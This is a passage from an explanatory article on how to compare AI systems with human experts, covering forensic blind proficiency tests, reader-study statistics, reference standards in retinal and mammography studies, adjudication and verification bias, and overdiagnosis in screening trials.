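In March 2026 Undark reported that the journal had opened an investigation into the paper because of concerns about it. The journal's editor, Michael Peat, confirmed this, and no outcome appears to be public. Stout, whose laboratory supplied the data, thinks something does change when examiners know they are being tested, but he doubts that results from 11 people would apply to the roughly 900 firearms examiners he estimates work nationwide.

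### What blind tests catch, and what they cost

A blind test goes through the same handling as real evidence, so it can expose failures unrelated to an examiner's perceptual judgment. In one Houston test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drug package, and the laboratory then added a third check. When a refrigerator failed for almost four hours, 16 of the 529 blood samples inside were blind tests. Their alcohol readings had not changed, so the laboratory could reasonably conclude that the real samples were also unaffected.

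Blind tests can also catch fraud. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory, reported results for drugs she had never tested. A dishonest analyst can do a declared test properly and still invent results in casework, but can't single out a test that looks like any other case.

Blind tests can also reveal mistakes by the people who prepare them. A Houston analyst once reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. Further analysis showed that the analyst was right and that the quality division had probably contaminated the sample. Hundl and colleagues say that every unexpected result so far has come from a preparation mistake. This may well be true, but a faulty sample that happened to produce the expected answer would have gone unnoticed.

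Money is not the main obstacle. In 2018 the laboratory spent about $29,000 on supplies for its blood tests, nothing on firearms and $20 on fingerprints, while commercial fingerprint tests cost over $6,000. Staff time costs more than supplies, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program needs at least two full-time people.

The larger drawback is that blind testing takes a long time to produce enough data. Houston collected 143 different-gun comparisons in five and a half years. At that pace, it would take about 35 years to collect the roughly 900 error-free comparisons needed to show a false positive rate below 1 in 300, even if every comparison were independent. The Ames researchers collected more than 2,000 non-matching comparisons in one declared study.

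Blind testing also does not make the items typical of casework. Houston deliberately chose difficult ones, and Neuman and colleagues warn that its inconclusive rate may not match the rate in real cases. The examiners behave normally as long as they don't notice the test, but the set of items they face is unusual. A black-box study has the advantage that its designers can choose the mix of items freely and give the same ones to many people.

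### Why few laboratories do it

In 2016 PCAST expected blind testing to be in wide use within five years, at least in large laboratories. Six years later, Neuman and colleagues knew of few forensic laboratories that had tried it and published the results. Gardner and Neuman (2023), in *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, describe adoption as slow but say that managers are increasingly interested and that some laboratories now run blind tests in almost all disciplines.

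A few programs came earlier. US military drug-testing laboratories have used blind samples since the 1980s but have not published the data in scientific journals, and the government laboratory in Ontario does a modest amount of blind testing. In 2018 Houston gave several other crime laboratories some of its prepared blood samples to run their own trials.

In November 2018, Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards brought together directors and quality managers from state and local forensic laboratories, who described practical and cultural obstacles to blind testing. CSAFE's summary of the resulting paper, *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, lists eight main challenges, including making realistic cases, paying for them, deciding what to measure, and making sure that nobody releases a test result as if it belonged to a real case.

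To run blind tests, Houston's laboratory depends on police officers who let it use their names, a records system that issues case numbers for crimes that never happened, and a sheriff willing to put invented people in a fingerprint database. It has not been able to get similar access to CODIS, the national DNA database, so its DNA tests stop before the search. A laboratory also has to keep its examiners from talking directly to detectives, because one phone call could reveal a test. Houston set up a separate case-management division in 2015 that keeps them apart. Preparing the fake paperwork takes time, and small laboratories often have no quality division to do it.

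Tests across many laboratories would produce data faster, but they are even harder to run. The FBI's fingerprint researchers judged it nearly infeasible to insert physical evidence into the casework of several laboratories, since each would need copies of the same items. Laboratories also follow different procedures, which makes it hard to combine their results. Outsiders would have trouble imitating each laboratory's paperwork, which even Houston's own staff sometimes got wrong.

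Examiners seem to resist blind testing less than some scholars had predicted. Gardner and Neuman surveyed 338 working fingerprint examiners and found that most had no strong opinion about it. Those whose laboratories already used blind testing viewed it significantly more favorably. They may have come to favor it through experience, or laboratories may have tended to adopt it where examiners were already willing.

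## Comparing AI with experts on past cases

Blind tests accumulate slowly, but hospitals and crime laboratories have thousands of finished cases on file, and a researcher can have experts and a model judge a few hundred of them within weeks. Many published claims that a model matches or beats specialists come from *reader studies*, in which several experts, called readers, judge the same set of past cases.

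Regulators often want to know how doctors perform with a model's help, and *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* defines the reader study in that context. But testing the claim that a model outperforms experts requires the model and the readers to judge the cases separately.

*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual rules. Readers should resemble the doctors who would do the work in practice, and they shouldn't know which patients have the disease or how common it is in the set. They see the images in random order. If they judge the same image twice, the two readings are usually at least a month apart so they forget the first. In a *fully crossed* design, every reader judges every case. In a *split-plot* design, different groups of readers judge different cases.

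### Why the readers are a sample too

Suppose five radiologists each read the same 200 scans that show cancer. They find 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70% of the cancers, an average of 80%, and a model finds 86%. A researcher who pools the 1,000 human readings gets a 95% confidence interval of about 77.5% to 82.5% for their average, so the model seems clearly better.

That interval is calculated as if any other radiologist would have done about as well as these five. But the five differ a lot, and another five could easily have averaged 75% or 85%. An interval based on the spread among the five goes from about 70% to 90%, which includes the model's 86%. The model did better than the average of these five radiologists, but the data don't show that it does better than radiologists in general.

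*Multi-reader multi-case analysis* treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger groups. In a fully crossed study with *R* readers and *C* cases, the variance of the readers' average score (the square of its standard error) is approximately

σ_R²/*R* + σ_C²/*C* + σ_RC²/(*R*·*C*)

Here σ_R² measures how much readers differ in skill, σ_C² measures how much cases differ in difficulty, and σ_RC² measures how much particular readers struggle with particular cases, plus random error. Adding cases shrinks only the last two terms. With the five radiologists above, the interval would extend about nine points on either side of the average even with unlimited scans.

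According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the FDA requires multi-reader multi-case studies to evaluate imaging tests before they go on sale. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites iMRMC, the FDA's software for the calculations in these studies.

A study can use many readers without having each one assess every case. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), a study of AI that assesses voice disorders by sound, gave each of 32 readers 25 patients chosen at random from 195. This produced 800 assessments, but some of the analyses treat the 32 readers as the independent units because answers from the same person are correlated.

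### Diabetic eye disease, with experts as the answer key

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-step scale. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) reported one of the early successes of neural networks in medical imaging. Their team at Google trained a network to detect "referable" disease, meaning moderate or worse damage, or signs of swelling near the center of the retina. They used 128,175 photographs that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded.

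For the test, Gulshan and colleagues invited the ophthalmologists whose own grading had been most consistent. Eight graded a set of 9,963 photographs, mostly from American clinics, and seven graded 1,748 from French hospitals. The majority vote was the reference standard. The network was measured by its *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. This equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.991 on the first set and 0.990 on the second.

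Their charts also show each ophthalmologist's sensitivity and specificity, scored against a majority that included that person's own vote. This favors the ophthalmologists, so it can't explain the network's good results. The bigger worry is that the network may have learned the panel's habits. Gulshan and colleagues call for a test on images whose standard doesn't come from experts who helped develop the algorithm. The labels were also shaky for referable images, which matter most. In the larger set, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the images that the panel labeled referable, and a four–four tie was enough for that label.

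Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, then examined how much the labels change when experts discuss their disagreements. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 new photographs separately, then discussed every image they disagreed on until all three agreed.

The specialists' final consensus put 210 photographs in the "moderate or worse" group. A majority vote of their separate grades had identified only 185 of these (88.1%) and had rated 22 of the other 25 as free of disease. Individually, the specialists had identified between 74% and 82%. A majority vote of three ophthalmologists outside the panel identified 83.8%.

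A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 69 cases the majority had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and in 39 the disagreement was about whether a mark was disease or an artifact. Krause and colleagues explain that artifacts often come from dust or a fault on the lens, so the same spot appears in many photographs. Graders can then repeat the same mistake, and a vote won't necessarily correct it.

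Changing the reference standard also changed the models' scores. The table shows the AUC for moderate or worse disease, starting with a close re-creation of the 2016 network.

| Reference standard | 2016 network | 2016 network, sharper images | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

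The older network looked worse against the more careful standard, but the new one, which its developers had tuned using a small set of discussed grades, did not.

Krause and colleagues concluded that the new network was about on par with individual specialists, but that comparison depends on the threshold. The network caught 97.1% of moderate or worse disease and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the other images. The three ophthalmologists caught about 75% and raised false alarms on 0.9% to 2.5%. The developers had set the threshold to miss as few cases as possible, which suits a screening program. Whether the network is better on these figures depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

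The consensus still comes from the same three people. They discussed only the images they had disagreed on, so any image that all three misread at first kept its wrong label.

### Mammograms, with biopsies and follow-up

In 2020 McKinney and colleagues compared an AI system with the decisions that radiologists had made on screening mammograms in the United States and Britain. They counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within roughly two to three years of the mammogram. A cancer that the radiologist had missed could therefore still count against the radiologist.

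The system's false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists' in the United States and 1.2 points lower in Britain. Its false negative rate was 9.4 points lower in the United States and 2.7 in Britain. British screening uses two readers for each mammogram, and in a simulation the AI cut the second reader's workload by 88% without worsening screening results by more than a preset margin.

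This standard is much more independent than a panel vote, but it favours the original radiologists. A woman usually has a biopsy because a radiologist saw something suspicious. If only the model flagged a tumour, the records confirm it only if the tumour is found during follow-up. Otherwise the case counts as a false alarm for the model and a correct all-clear for the radiologist. The model's real advantage could therefore be larger than the measured one.

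McKinney's team ran a separate reader study with six radiologists. The system beat all six, and its AUC was 11.5 points higher than their average. But six is a small sample. If a share *p* of all radiologists could outscore the system, the chance that none of six picked at random would do so is (1 − *p*)⁶, which is still 5% when *p* is 39%. The result is therefore consistent with the system being better than every radiologist, but also with more than a third of radiologists being better than the system.

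#### The average reader may not exist

Averaging radiologists' sensitivities and specificities can make them look worse than they are. This can happen when two radiologists are equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue (for example, both have a *d′* of 2) but use different thresholds.

| | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious radiologist | 2% | 48% |
| Bold radiologist | 30% | 93% |
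| Average of the two | 16% | 70% |
| Equally skilled model | 16% | 84% |

The model seems to find 14 percentage points more of the cancers than the average radiologist at the same false positive rate, although the model and both radiologists have the same skill. This happens because the curve linking detection rate to false positive rate bends, so the average of the two radiologists' results falls below it.

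*Docs are ROCs* (2020) proposes fitting a curve through the readers' results with a method from meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies. The paper applies the method to McKinney's radiologists and finds that only a few, who had read few of the cases, did worse than the "average" point. The radiologists' results were oddly distributed, probably because clinics monitor how often each radiologist raises a false alarm. The argument is about the size of the model's advantage and doesn't rule out a real one.

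#### Whether the model found the right spot

A biopsy can also show whether a reader was right for the right reason. If a model flags the left breast because of a harmless calcification and misses a tumour two inches away, a study that scores whole breasts gives it full credit. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored a commercial system twice, by breast and by the location of each lesion, on 1,200 mammograms from Britain's screening program. It compared the system with 1,258 trained readers, which largely removes the problem of a small human sample. However, the readers' answers came from a quality-assurance scheme, so they knew they were taking a test.

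### Faces, with known identity

Face comparison allows an even firmer standard, because researchers can know who is in each photograph. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) showed people pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. They used data on earlier human and computer performance to choose difficult pairs. People answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly the same" to "strongly different", which let the researchers calculate an AUC for each person.

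| Group | People | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who do faster and less rigorous checks | 30 | 0.87 |
| Superrecognizers, untrained people with a gift for faces | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The four algorithms dated from 2015 to 2017. The oldest scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the newest scored 0.96, a little above the median examiner. The other two scored 0.76 and 0.85. The researchers checked that none of the four had trained on images from the test's source.

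The newest algorithm did better than the median examiner, but 35% of the examiners did better than it, so whether it beat the experts depends on which experts are meant. Every specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student. The differences among examiners, reviewers and superrecognizers were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that training matters more than talent.

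Phillips and colleagues also averaged several people's ratings of each pair. Four examiners together had a median AUC of 1.0, which means no errors. One examiner averaged with the newest algorithm also reached a median of 1.0 and did significantly better than two examiners together. A model that beats the typical examiner may still do worse than a small team of examiners. The perfect scores also show that the test was too easy or too short to tell the best teams apart.

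This study gave the experts better conditions than most studies do. Examiners had three months to finish, whereas earlier tests had shown each pair for at most 30 seconds. But the students did the whole test in one session, so some of the gap between them and the examiners may come from the examiners' extra time rather than their skill.

### General-purpose models against radiologists

The systems described so far were built for one task, but researchers have also tested general-purpose models. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared five of them with four board-certified radiologists and four trainees on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists averaged 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

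The analysis averages the four radiologists' scores on each case before comparing across cases, so it accounts for variation between cases but not between radiologists. This hardly matters when the gap is 53 points. But newer models have replaced all five, so the result describes models from 2025, not current ones.

In the chest X-ray study by Elangovan and colleagues, the general-purpose models also came fairly close to the radiologists on lung opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. Three radiologists averaged an F1 score of 0.86 across all 500 X-rays, compared with 0.83 for GPT 5.1 and 0.81 for Gemini 3. On the 269 X-rays where the labeling panel was unanimous, the radiologists were right 96% of the time and both models 89%, so the models made almost three times as many errors on the clearest cases. About half of those X-rays showed lung opacity, which makes this much firmer evidence than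 the comparison for enlarged hearts, where only six of the unanimous X-rays showed the condition.

Specialized models do better, but the margins can be small. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that its model, VersaMammo, matched senior radiologists at assigning mammograms to the standard risk categories. The model's average F1 was 52.9%, against 51.1% for the seniors and 46.1% for mid-level radiologists. The study had only about two radiologists at each of three experience levels, so a different pair of seniors could easily have reversed the order. With the model's help, the mid-level radiologists scored higher than the seniors (56.4% against 55.0%), which looks more like noise than a real difference in skill.

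Junior radiologists also agreed with one another much more when they used the model. The paper counts this as an improvement in consistency, and it may be one, but people who take advice from the same source will agree more even when the advice is wrong.

### Why a database-search score is not an examiner's error rate

The US standards agency NIST runs ongoing tests of commercial face and fingerprint recognition software. Its face evaluations cover one-to-one comparison (deciding whether two photographs show the same person) and one-to-many search. Its test for crime-scene fingerprints, the Evaluation of Latent Fingerprint Technologies, measures search performance.

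Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy* reported one round of results from the fingerprint test. A program from the company ROC had the lowest *rank-5* error rate recorded up to then. The true match was missing from its top five candidates in 1.94% of searches, and in 0.35% when the print came with extra feature data, which examiners usually mark by hand. On a set of FBI prints, HiSign's program did best, missing 2.13% of true matches at a threshold where 1% of searches for people not in the database produced a false candidate.

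The 1.94% isn't comparable to the roughly 5% of matching pairs that examiners wrongly excluded in the most recent large fingerprint study, because a rank-5 score doesn't measure a decision. The program always lists five candidates, and someone still has to decide whether any of them left the print. If the right person isn't in the database, all five are wrong, and the rank-5 score doesn't reflect that.

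The false alarm rates are even further apart. Suppose a database holds a million prints and 1% of searches produce a false candidate. If the comparisons were independent, the software's false match rate would be about 1 in 100 million per comparison. Examiners in that study wrongly matched about 1 in 500 non-matching pairs. This doesn't show that the software is 200,000 times more accurate, because the examiners' non-matching pairs came from database searches that had picked out look-alikes, while nearly all of the million prints look nothing like the one in question.

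Search scores also depend heavily on the prints and the database. Houston's blind tests found the right person in the top ten results in 41.7% of searches, while the best program in the NIST test put the right person in the top five in about 98%.

For a fair comparison, the researcher would give the program the same pairs as the examiners and make it choose between match, non-match and inconclusive at a threshold fixed beforehand. The choice of look-alikes can still bias the result. If a search program chose them, they are non-matching pairs that a program scored as close matches, so the test would be biased against programs that work in a similar way. Look-alikes chosen by examiners would bias it against examiners.

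### When adjudicators settle the disagreements

When no biopsy or record of identity exists to establish the correct answer, a researcher may ask senior experts, called adjudicators, to rule on every item where the model and the expert disagree. This saves work, but even a modest preference for the human answer can make the model look worse than an equally accurate expert.

Suppose an expert and a model each judge 1,000 items with two possible answers. Each is right on 90% of them, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 810 items and both wrong on 10. Only the expert is right on 90, and only the model on another 90, so they disagree on 180. Suppose also that the adjudicators always recognize when the expert is right, but wrongly side with the expert on 20% of the items where only the model is right. The table shows how many items the expert and the model are each credited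 with getting right.

| | Items | Credit to the model | Credit to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Only the expert right | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Only the model right | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **892** | **928** |

The model scores 89.2% and the expert 92.8%, so the model appears to make 108 errors and the expert 72, when both made 100. The same kind of bias can hide a real advantage. A model that is right 95% of the time makes half as many errors as an expert who is right 90% of the time, but the two would tie if adjudicators wrongly sided with the expert in about 26% of the cases where only the model was right.

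The last row of the table shows a separate problem. With only two possible answers, an expert and a model that are both wrong must agree, so the item never reaches the adjudicators and both are marked correct. Two readers who are each right 90% of the time would therefore each score 91%, even with perfect adjudicators. Ten items in 1,000 is a small distortion, but the number would be much larger if the model had learned the experts' shared errors.

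The researcher can look for these errors by sending the adjudicators some of the items everyone agreed on. A random 100 of the 820 agreed items would have about a 27% chance of containing none of the ten mistakes, so the sample needs to be fairly large. The check works only if the adjudicators don't make the same mistakes.

#### What blinding can fix

*Blinding* the adjudicators means hiding which answer came from the model and which from the expert, so they can't favor a colleague or distrust a machine. If they still err 20% of the time, but equally in both directions, the expert and the model in the example both score 91%.

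Blinding doesn't make adjudicators more accurate, and their random errors shrink real differences. If a model is 95% accurate and an expert is 90% accurate, blinded adjudicators who are wrong on 20% of the disputed items would find a gap of three points instead of five. As Elangovan and colleagues point out, an adjudicator's label is one more expert opinion, and a different adjudicator might have chosen the other answer.

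The researcher also has to remove clues to whether a judgment came from the expert or the AI. A radiologist's free text and a program's standard phrases are easy to tell apart, so both need to go into the same format.

It also matters whether adjudicators see an answer before they judge. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, studied two programs that link names in a text to the right Wikipedia page. The programs scored poorly against existing human labels. But when the researchers showed the programs' links to online workers, who could accept, change or remove them, the workers accepted nearly all of them, about as often as they accepted the original human labels, or more often.

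The human labels may really have been worse. But Ding and colleagues also describe the *default effect*, people's tendency to accept whatever option they are shown. An adjudicator who sees only the model's answer and has to say whether it is acceptable will probably be lenient. It is safer to have adjudicators judge the item without seeing either answer, then compare the answers.

### Unequal conditions

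Even a study with a good reference standard and proper statistics can favor the AI or the experts through what it shows each of them, which cases it includes, or where the experts read the cases.

**Missing information.** Doctors normally know a patient's age and symptoms and can look at earlier images, so they perform worse in a reader study that removes this information than they do in practice. Other studies give the doctors more information than the AI. In *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings*, a study of breast ultrasound, ten radiologists saw the patient's age and the technologist's notes, such as where a woman had felt a lump, while the AI saw only the images. A study of who reads images better should give both the same inputs, but a study of whether the AI should replace the current reader should give each the information it would have in real use.

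**An unusual mix of cases.** Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers add cancer cases to the test set to get enough of them. In the ultrasound study, the experts were told that cancers had been added, but not how many. An expert who expects many cancers may lower the threshold for calling one, while the model's threshold stays where the developer set it.

The healthy cases can be unusual too. Of the 951 breasts without cancer in the ultrasound study, 535 (56%) had undergone a biopsy that found only benign tissue. Somebody had presumably found those breasts suspicious, so they had already caused a false alarm in the clinic. Radiologists will probably raise more false alarms on such a set than on ordinary patients, and a model that makes different mistakes will look better by comparison.

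In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how a high cancer rate affects radiologists' judgments. They used mammograms from 2010 to 2013 of women, half of whom had cancer according to two years of follow-up. Radiologists read the mammograms in pairs, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. The researchers also had the original clinical readings, so they could compare the study readings with doctors' judgments of the same images when cancer was rare. This comparison can't completely isolate the effect of the cancer rate, because the study readings also took place years later and outside the clinic.

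**Test cases in the training data.** A model trained on a test image and its label can reproduce the label. If 20% of the test consists of such images, a model that is right on 85% of new cases can score 88%. Developers of a specialized system can check for overlap, as Phillips and colleagues did. This is much harder for a general-purpose model trained on large parts of the internet. Krause and colleagues, for example, posted the specialists' agreed grades for the French photographs on a public website. This was useful to other researchers, but it makes those photographs a risky test for later models.

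**The laboratory effect.** Radiologists may perform differently in a study than in the clinic. In 2008 David Gur and colleagues reported that nine radiologists decided more accurately which women to recall when reading mammograms in the clinic than when rereading the same mammograms in a laboratory study. They also differed more from one another in the laboratory. When a model beats radiologists in such a study, the radiologists may be performing below their usual standard.

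The effect can also go the other way. The retina specialists in Krause's study said they had been more precise while settling the labels than they usually are in practice. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged they didn't know whether grading photographs online had affected how well their ophthalmologists did.

Researchers can avoid the laboratory effect by scoring the decisions that doctors made at the time, as McKinney's team did in its main comparison. Those doctors had their usual information and patients, and their decisions had real consequences. But those decisions also largely determined who had a biopsy, so the reference standard favors the original readers.

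## Trials and follow-up that reveal the answer later

When everyone who reads a mammogram misses a tumour, the tumour often keeps growing until the woman notices it. Screening programs call a cancer found this way, between two screening visits, an *interval cancer*. Interval cancers give researchers a reference standard that doesn't depend on how anyone read the mammogram, although a pathologist still has to examine the tissue. Researchers have to wait years for these results, which cover only the missed cancers that grow fast enough to be found between visits.

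### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial program first scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The program also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

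*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reports how many cancers doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening or within two years of her last screening. The table adds group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

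| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found a larger share of the cancers, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the AI group needed about 44% fewer readings.

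The researchers had set out to show only that AI support did not leave many more cancers undetected. In a *non-inferiority trial*, researchers test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin they fixed beforehand. The margin was 20%, so AI support would pass if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 1.2 times the control group's. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.2, so the trial narrowly succeeded.

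The same interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline treats the 12% reduction as established. Among the 106,000 women there were only 175 interval cancers, 82 in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11.

A radiologist looked at every mammogram in the AI group. The trial therefore compares one or two radiologists with AI support to two without it, and doesn't compare the AI's own answers with an expert's. The gain may have come from the program helping radiologists find suspicious areas, or from sending the second radiologist to the mammograms that most needed one. A program less accurate than either radiologist could still have produced the gain if it caught some cancers they missed.

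### AI as a reader in its own right

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's mammography system, run on old mammograms from 115,973 British women, with the first radiologist or other trained reader who had seen each one. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, counted every cancer doctors found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round.

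The AI caught 54.1% of these cancers and the first reader caught 43.7%. Both figures are low, possibly because some of the cancers were invisible or not yet there when the women had their mammograms. The AI also raised false alarms on 5.7% of the women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the first reader. In the whole group, the AI caught about 200 more cancers than the first reader and raised about 1,000 more false alarms.

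Kelly and colleagues call the AI's specificity non-inferior, but that label matters less than the margin they allowed, which was five percentage points. The first reader's specificity was 95.2%, so an AI with 90.2% would have been at the limit of that margin, with about twice as many false alarms.

The AI did best on women attending their first screening. It made far fewer false alarms, recalling 7.1% of the women for more tests while the first reader recalled 11.8%, and it found slightly more cancers (10.0 per 1,000 against 9.2, a gap that could be chance). First screenings are the fairest test of who reads a set of images better, because at later visits readers can look back at a woman's earlier mammograms, which this system doesn't use.

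A good reader may still add little to a team. When the two readers in British screening disagree, or in some places whenever either proposes a recall, other readers decide the case in a step called *arbitration*. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with the same Google system for 45,602 women and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that needed it. The table shows the share of each kind of cancer that each procedure caught.

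| | Two human readers | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| All cancers, after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |

The arbitrators overruled most of the AI's early detections. They rejected 93 correct recalls by the AI, and 80 of those cancers were found only later. They had some reason to be sceptical, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location. Arbitration also removed most of the false alarms. The final result was non-inferior to that of two human readers and required 46% fewer initial readings, although the number of arbitrations rose by 53%.

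Prospective studies, which follow women from the day of the mammogram, have mostly used AI alongside radiologists. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a Swedish study of about 58,000 women in which one radiologist plus AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists detected 250. In the Spanish trial in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The 31,301 women also had the standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both procedures on the same people. The AI procedure cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but it recalled 14.8% more women and failed the non-inferiority test on that measure.

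Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its answers. The AI reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, which met targets agreed with the US regulator. Because the trial compared the AI with targets rather than with experts, it doesn't show whether the AI was better than an expert.

### Cancers that nobody biopsied

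*Verification bias* is the error, which can be large, that results when the decision to check an answer depends on the judgment of one of the readers being compared, as it did in McKinney's mammography study.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. A radiologist flags 70 of the cancers and a model flags 80, with 60 in common, and each also flags 300 healthy women. If doctors biopsy only the women the radiologist flagged, they confirm 70 cancers. The 20 that only the model flagged look like false alarms, and the 10 that neither flagged look like healthy women. If half of each group surfaces within two years, follow-up reveals 10 cancers that only the model flagged and 5 that neither flagged.

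| Evidence about who has cancer | Known cancers | Radiologist's sensitivity | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies of women the radiologist flagged | 70 | 100% | 86% |
| Biopsies and two years of follow-up | 85 | 82% | 82% |
| The full truth | 100 | 70% | 80% |

Judged by biopsies alone, the model looks clearly worse than the experts, and even with follow-up it only ties them. Using biopsies alone also raises its measured false positive rate from 3.0% to 3.2% (320 of 9,930). The increase is small only because cancer is rare.

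Real data show the same pattern. Kelly and colleagues' system caught 91.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found. The original screening scores 100% on those by definition, so without follow-up the AI would have appeared weaker.

The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* set a commercial AI's threshold so that its specificity matched the first readers' across 249,402 screenings. The AI caught fewer of the cancers found at screening (1,156 against 1,252) but three times as many interval cancers (117 against 39), so the totals were almost equal (1,273 against 1,291). But the reference standard still favoured the humans, because some slow-growing cancers take longer to surface than its 24 months of follow-up.

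An AI that only matched the first reader wouldn't match the program either. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a companion study of the same region, reported a sensitivity of 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for two readers with arbitration.

According to *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence*, most retrospective studies are biased because they checked different women's results in different ways. Longer follow-up reduces this bias. For *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Norwegian researchers collected mammograms with high AI scores from women without cancer, and counted a woman as cancer-free only after two further clear screening rounds.

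A prospective study can provide a more direct remedy by acting on the model's flags. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 1,345 women in Aberdeen whom an AI had flagged but routine double reading had cleared. Human reviewers reread these mammograms and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The other 1,290 had no further tests and their three-year follow-up isn't available yet, so 11 is the minimum number of cancers that the AI caught and the first two readers missed.

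### Finding more cancer is not always being more accurate

*Overdiagnosis* means finding a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient. Some cancers grow so slowly that the person dies of something else first. A biopsy can't identify these cancers, because the pathologist sees what the cells look like now, not how they would have behaved over the next 20 years. The patient may still have surgery, and the study counts the detection as a success.

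The Swedish trial's figures are consistent with this. They imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 and 93 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Randomization should give two groups of this size similar numbers of cancers, yet the AI group had about 65 more known cancers.

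Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance. Others are probably cancers that radiologists would have found at the next screening, which would be a real gain, and the rest may be overdiagnosed. Each extra cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helps the patient. With the same 82 interval cancers but only as many known cancers per woman as the control group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of about 77% instead of 80.5%. That is still above the control group's 73.8%, but the gap is about half as large.

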